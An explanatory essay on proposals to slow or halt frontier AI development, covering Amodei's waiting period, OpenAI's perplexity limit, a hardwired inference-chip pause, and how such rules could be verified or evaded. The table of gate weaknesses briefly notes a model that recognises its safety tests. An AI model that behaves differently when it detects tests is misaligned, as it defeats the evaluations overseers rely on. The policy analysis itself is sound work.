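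According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, e⁻²⁰⁰, and so predict it equally well. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, while one that divides it into 80 has a perplexity of e^2.5, or about 12.2. Laboratories could correct for this by measuring per character on an agreed text, but they would have to keep that text out of the training data.

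The second problem is harder to fix, because post-training and longer reasoning could make a model far more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Perplexity also compares models with one another, but the proposed limit is relative to people, so somebody would have to decide which score counts as "too far beyond us". Altman and Brockman do want other evaluations used alongside perplexity.

Their condition for passing the first threshold is monitorability, meaning that people can still oversee what a model is doing. This addresses the weakness OpenAI found in its monitoring of Astra. But they gave no value for the first limit, and Diario TI notes that they named no verifier or penalty. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

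In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. It differs from Amodei's plan mainly in who would decide. Altman and Brockman rely on standards shared between laboratories and give governments no specific role, although they say society must settle how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Amodei wants a law, though he welcomed the publication of OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure.

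### Objections to Amodei's plan

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Part 2 appeared. Tech Trenches wrote that AI companies had been warning of danger and asking for regulation since 2019, and that "the only new thing on November 30 is the ticker". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions a similar reading of the September essay as marketing ahead of the listing, but takes Amodei's worries at face value.

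The suspicion is reasonable, but the rule could still be a good one. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so having to wait before using new models for research would slow the company's own work. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check its delays, which is also a reason to pass a law that would let outsiders check every developer's delays.

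The law's definition of a more capable model would determine whether the wait protected Anthropic's position. If the law delayed only models that beat the best in the industry, only the leader would have to wait, and its rivals would gain ground. If it delayed any model that was much better than its developer's previous one, every frontier company would have to wait, and their ranking would change less. A self-interested leader would prefer the second definition, but Anthropic's voluntary rule, which covers models that advance the frontier, seems closer to the first.

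Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thought the plan would let established laboratories write the rules and, in the words of Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), "close the club behind them". Amodei answers that smaller companies would be exempt. A start-up would have to meet the rules only once it built a frontier model, and by then it could probably afford the lawyers to comply.

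Le Pogam also said that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, an objection that is harder to answer. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the authorities would have to follow clear procedures. That would limit arbitrary orders, but it wouldn't prevent the regulatory capture that Marcus and Hawley feared in 2023, or give an agency the expertise to use its power well.

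Amodei takes the objection about foreign competition most seriously, and it is one of his reasons for rejecting a full pause. He says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about right and Chinese developers don't slow down, a 60-day wait would use up roughly a third to two-thirds of the lead, and a two-year pause would use up all of it.

Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting chip exports and China's remote access to data centres. The Indian Express reports that he also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Slower progress in America would also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they depend on copying. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that this weakens the objection.

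American rivals are a more immediate problem for Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick spoke of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company, and between mid-October and 18 November Google launched four Gemini 4 frontier models. A federal law would bind Google, but Anthropic's voluntary commitment doesn't.

Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop, but he first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h and revised this to 85 after Part 2. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. In that case, 14-day waits would add at most 84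 days and 75-day waits at most 450, even if all research stopped during them. Research would continue, so the real delay would be shorter.

Häggström is right that a wait of this length is no substitute for knowing whether the next model is safe. It would mainly give evaluators time to find out, and it needs to be paired with the halt power in case they find something bad.

### The state of legislation in Congress

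Amodei published what he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", which is not yet a bill. He supports three bills aimed at China, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. None of them would impose testing rules or a waiting period on American developers.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar wrote in response to Amodei that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

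Any bill that Congress has not passed by the start of January lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that Democrats are due to take control of Congress that month. They could then hold hearings and bring a bill to a vote, but President Trump has refused to slow AI development, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

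## Proposals for longer halts and their enforcement

Amodei's proposed wait would slow development without stopping it. Since October 2025, scientists and campaigners have asked for much longer halts. Employees of the AI companies, including Amodei, have asked more modestly for tools that would let governments slow development if they chose to.

### Four demands

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and public support, a condition quoted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It sets no end date. Neither part of the condition is easy to measure. The statement names no body that would decide when scientists agree, and the most eminent ones have disagreed about AI for years. Polls give some measure of public support. josefely (2026), in *How could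 the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. But public opinion can change for reasons unrelated to whether superintelligence is safe.

The ban also covers something that doesn't exist yet, so a government enforcing the ban would have to decide which training runs might produce it. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computation used in training and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI under the agreement, which might last for decades.

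Twenty-six researchers proposed halting frontier training for about ten years in a working paper published in early October 2026. They include the statistician William Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen. Their plan has by far the most detailed account of enforcement.

The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* makes a broader demand for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. The headline leaves open whether the halt would end on a date, on a condition or not at all, and a government would need to settle this before it could sign up.

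The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to stop, so Amodei could sign it while calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. Any of the other proposals would need such tools, which take years to build. But signing requires very little of a company, and a government could build the tools and never use them.

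### The hardwired pause, step by step

The working paper relies on a difference between running a model and training one. When a model answers a question, a process called inference, a chip reads the model's weights and calculates a reply. In training, chips must also repeatedly work out how to change the weights and store the new values. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs. Holliday told Nautilus that the chip's makers could also configure it to run only approved models.

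The plan would work roughly like this:

1. The United States and China agree to pause, each on condition that it can verify the other's compliance.
2. Governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models. They can do this because the supply chain has very few suppliers. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss.
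3. Officials find and register the existing chips. Inspectors check that the owners use them for inference and not for training.
4. Factories produce inference-only chips instead.
5. Once there are enough of the new chips, owners phase out the old ones. Some could go to internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared, open research.

The most restrictive kind of chip already exists. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, made by the Toronto start-up Taalas, which has one Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently built into its circuits. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. No one had independently tested these figures when AI Central published them, and the model is far smaller than a frontier model.

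Etching a model into silicon makes it harder to correct. Cloud providers can retire a faulty model, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have at least some procedures for limiting customers or withdrawing a model version. If inspectors discovered a serious fault in an approved model after factories had etched it into millions of chips, its owners might have to replace the chips. The HC1 does have memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. These might fix some faults, but a regulator would have to approve the adapters too.

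### Could the economy bear it?

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that during a ten-year pause, companies would keep their existing models and run them on efficient new chips. At present, few buyers want a chip that runs only one model, because a better model soon replaces that model. During the pause, the chip would stay useful, so there would be more reason to build it.

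This answer works well for businesses that use AI, but it is less reassuring for investors who paid for the prospect of stronger models, or for owners of expensive chips who would have to retire them early. The pause would also protect the companies whose models were already approved, since nobody could train a frontier rival. The three professors concede that developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevented it. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the same complaint from critics of a slowdown among the largest companies.

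### What could defeat it

Anyone violating a halt would need chips that inspectors had missed, and Fithian thinks it would be very hard to hide enough of them. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Chips also leave a trail of sales records and tax claims. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) reports the team's finding that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips.

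That figure looks optimistic. A business declares its chips to the tax office because it wants the deduction, but a government hiding chips has no such reason. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that it is considerably easier to track new chips than those already sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the United States already has trouble enforcing its limits on chip exports because of inefficient methods and a lack of resources. Most of the improvements it recommends still depend on documents that an exporter or owner could falsify, though several checks together would make evasion harder.

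Even if inspectors found 99.9 percent of chips, that might not be enough to enforce a ten-year halt, because better training methods need fewer chips. Suppose that Astra's training took 100,000 chips five months, that the world has 20 million such chips (an invented figure), and that inspectors miss one in a thousand. A cheat would then have 20,000 chips. Suppose also that training methods become twice as efficient every year, the rate Amodei gave the Senate in 2023. After *t* years, repeating Astra's training would take 500,000/2^*t* chip-months.

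| Years into the pause | Chips needed to repeat Astra in five months | Time needed with 20,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 25 months |
| 3 | 12,500 | 3 months |
| 5 | about 3,100 | 24 days |
| 10 | about 100 | Less than a day |

Repeating Astra would not advance the frontier, since everybody would still have models of that strength. A run with 100 times Astra's compute would take the cheater about 200 years at the start of the pause, but only about 74 days in the tenth year. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause because researchers couldn't test them at full scale, but the length of the pause depends heavily on how fast they improve, as the three professors acknowledge. The EA Forum post *is a pause enforceable new paper out* suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which officials cannot catch a training run.

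Inspectors enforcing a longer halt would need to monitor research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers ways to stop people from using existing models to find better methods. Such research is harder to stop than a large training run because inference needs relatively few chips. To be confident that none was taking place, inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant group of chips, and monitoring declared sites would not reveal work at a secret one.

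The hardwired pause does address one weakness of a rival plan. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is as good as the top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing during such a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster each year, which leaves the other country less time to respond. Stopping production of training-capable chips would make that response time shrink more slowly, but improvements in training methods would continue to shorten it.

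A country might also leave the agreement. Eichengreen and his colleagues argue that governments are playing a repeated game, in which the gain from cheating today may be much smaller than the loss when cooperation collapses. That argument holds for trade disputes and many kinds of weapon, but it is weaker here because a government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage would not worry much about losing future cooperation.

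The professors also point to nuclear arms control as a reason to try. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the same history against them. There were five recognised nuclear states when the Non-Proliferation Treaty began, and four more countries have since built the bomb. The article mostly credits American protection of allies for keeping the number from rising further. Four in over half a century is a fairly good record for a treaty meant to keep the number small, but an AI halt might need a better one, since a single undetected breach could produce the system everyone had agreed not to build.

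### Is a halt easier to verify than a gate?

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. It lists things a verifier might establish, including the size of a training run, the results of safety tests and the uses of a model. The evidence a verifier needs depends on the rule being checked.

| Rule | What a verifier could observe | What a cheat could exploit |
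|---|---|---|
| No new training-capable chips | Factories, chip-printing machines, shipments | A secret factory, or a way of making chips without a huge plant |
| No frontier training | Data centres, the number of chips, the work they do | Hidden chips; training runs too small to notice |
| A cap on the size of training runs | The computation used in each declared run | Better methods that get more out of the same computation |
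| A gate based on tests | Test results and the model that produced them | Weak tests; a model that recognises them |
| A gate based on company conduct | Staff, code, internal messages and logs | Work outside the systems that inspectors can see |

*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) includes sampled recomputation among the possible ways to check a halt. The owner of a data centre records the inference its chips have done. A verifier picks some of those records at random, repeats the calculations on a trusted machine and compares the answers. If a share *c* of the records is false, *n* checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ. If a secret run uses 100,000 chips in a fleet of a million, and the owner hides it by falsifying a tenth of the records, 44 checks have a 99 percent chance of exposing it.

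Detecting a frontier training run is statistically much easier than detecting rare failures in safety tests, because a run that large is not a rare event. But the checks cover only the work that the owner records, so the verifier also needs a way to detect unrecorded work on the chips. Fithian admits that the tools for all this are still in development.

To enforce a gate, the verifier has to judge a company's tests and behaviour as well as count its machines. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the frontier companies. They could read messages, work logs and code, and see how the company was using its chips, but could not change anything. They could probably check fairly detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI carry out AI research by itself. Each government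 would have to let its rival's inspectors read its leading companies' secrets, which seems much harder to accept than a chip count.

So a halt is probably easier to verify, at least for its first few years. Lifland and colleagues also think a plain pause is relatively simple to enforce, while a rule based on risk assessment is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government because assessing risk is subjective. The advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper. Lui also warns against putting most of the effort into inference-only checks. If nobody develops ways to verify limited training, governments will be unable to allow some of it later, and might have to choose between a complete halt and no halt at all.

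A halt still requires someone to judge models. If inference-only chips run only approved models, the approvals will depend on the same imperfect tests that a gate would use.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump refuses to slow AI development because of competition with China. In September 2026 he told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

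His administration has still been willing to stop particular models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable ones, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everybody, and noted that rival systems had the same vulnerability. Because the danger remained elsewhere, this is evidence against halting a single company, though the article treats it as evidence that halts don't work at all. The suspension also suggests that the federal government can stop an American developer at short notice, contrary to what Senator Booker supposed in 2023.

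China's foreign ministry criticised the calls for a slowdown that month. TechRadar reports that the ministry described them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and that its spokesman Guo Jiakun said confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. The ministry was responding to Amodei, who had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and who wants to keep advanced chips out of China. A government could reject his plan and still accept a halt that bound both countries equally, but nothing Guo said commits China to one. Some Chinese scholars also doubt the companies' motives. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic had earlier called for a coordinated pause in June, around the time of a share offering.

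The two governments have agreed to talk, but neither promised to slow AI development. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China calls the latter an AI dialogue. IFP, an American think tank that assessed the employees' statement, recommends using the talks to prepare methods of verification. It also wants Congress to give the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, at least $84 million a year. This work would have to come before any pause, and it wouldn't require either president to change his mind about one.

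Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining, but the working paper's full ten-year pause depends on both countries. Fithian thinks the chip suppliers' home countries could slow down a superpower that refused to pause, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than getting it to agree. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part of the plan, but that it could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled important infrastructure.

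### The cost of waiting

If stronger AI would find cures or make people richer, a long halt would delay those benefits, and some people would die of diseases that it would have cured. Supporters of a halt reply that the world has hardly begun to use existing AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", but that people would enjoy the abundance only if they avoided the risks.

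The reply shows that a halt would sacrifice less, but some benefits surely do depend on models that nobody has trained yet. The scientific preserves might supply a few of these benefits, for instance through specialised medical models, if inspectors could ensure that the work there stayed within its declared purpose.

Suppose, for illustration, that stronger AI would save three million lives a year and that a halt delays this by ten years, so that 30 million lives are lost. Counting only people alive today, the halt saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by more than 30 million/8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points. For a 50-year ban, the threshold is about 1.9 points. Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent would find either easy to justify, while somebody who agrees with William Dally that uncontrollable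 AI is science fiction would accept neither. A ban that ends only on scientific consensus could also go on indefinitely, and the number of lives lost to the delay would keep rising.

The calculation assumes that a halt lowers risk, which depends on when the halt starts and what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that pauses for 12 months at some point during rapid progress. The company's current model can still cause harm during the pause, which adds some risk, but the company also learns things that make later models safer. A pause at the start adds 0.028 on the paper's scale of accumulated risk and later prevents 0.201. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the company's current model is so dangerous that waiting adds more risk than the learning removes.

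These numbers come from one scenario, and the result assumes that danger rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If faster progress is disproportionately dangerous, the company's rush to catch up afterward could cancel the benefit of an early pause. But the point about the held model applies to any long halt that leaves existing AI in use. Under the hardwired pause, criminals and hostile states would have up to ten years to learn how to misuse the approved models, and defenders would have just as long to prepare.
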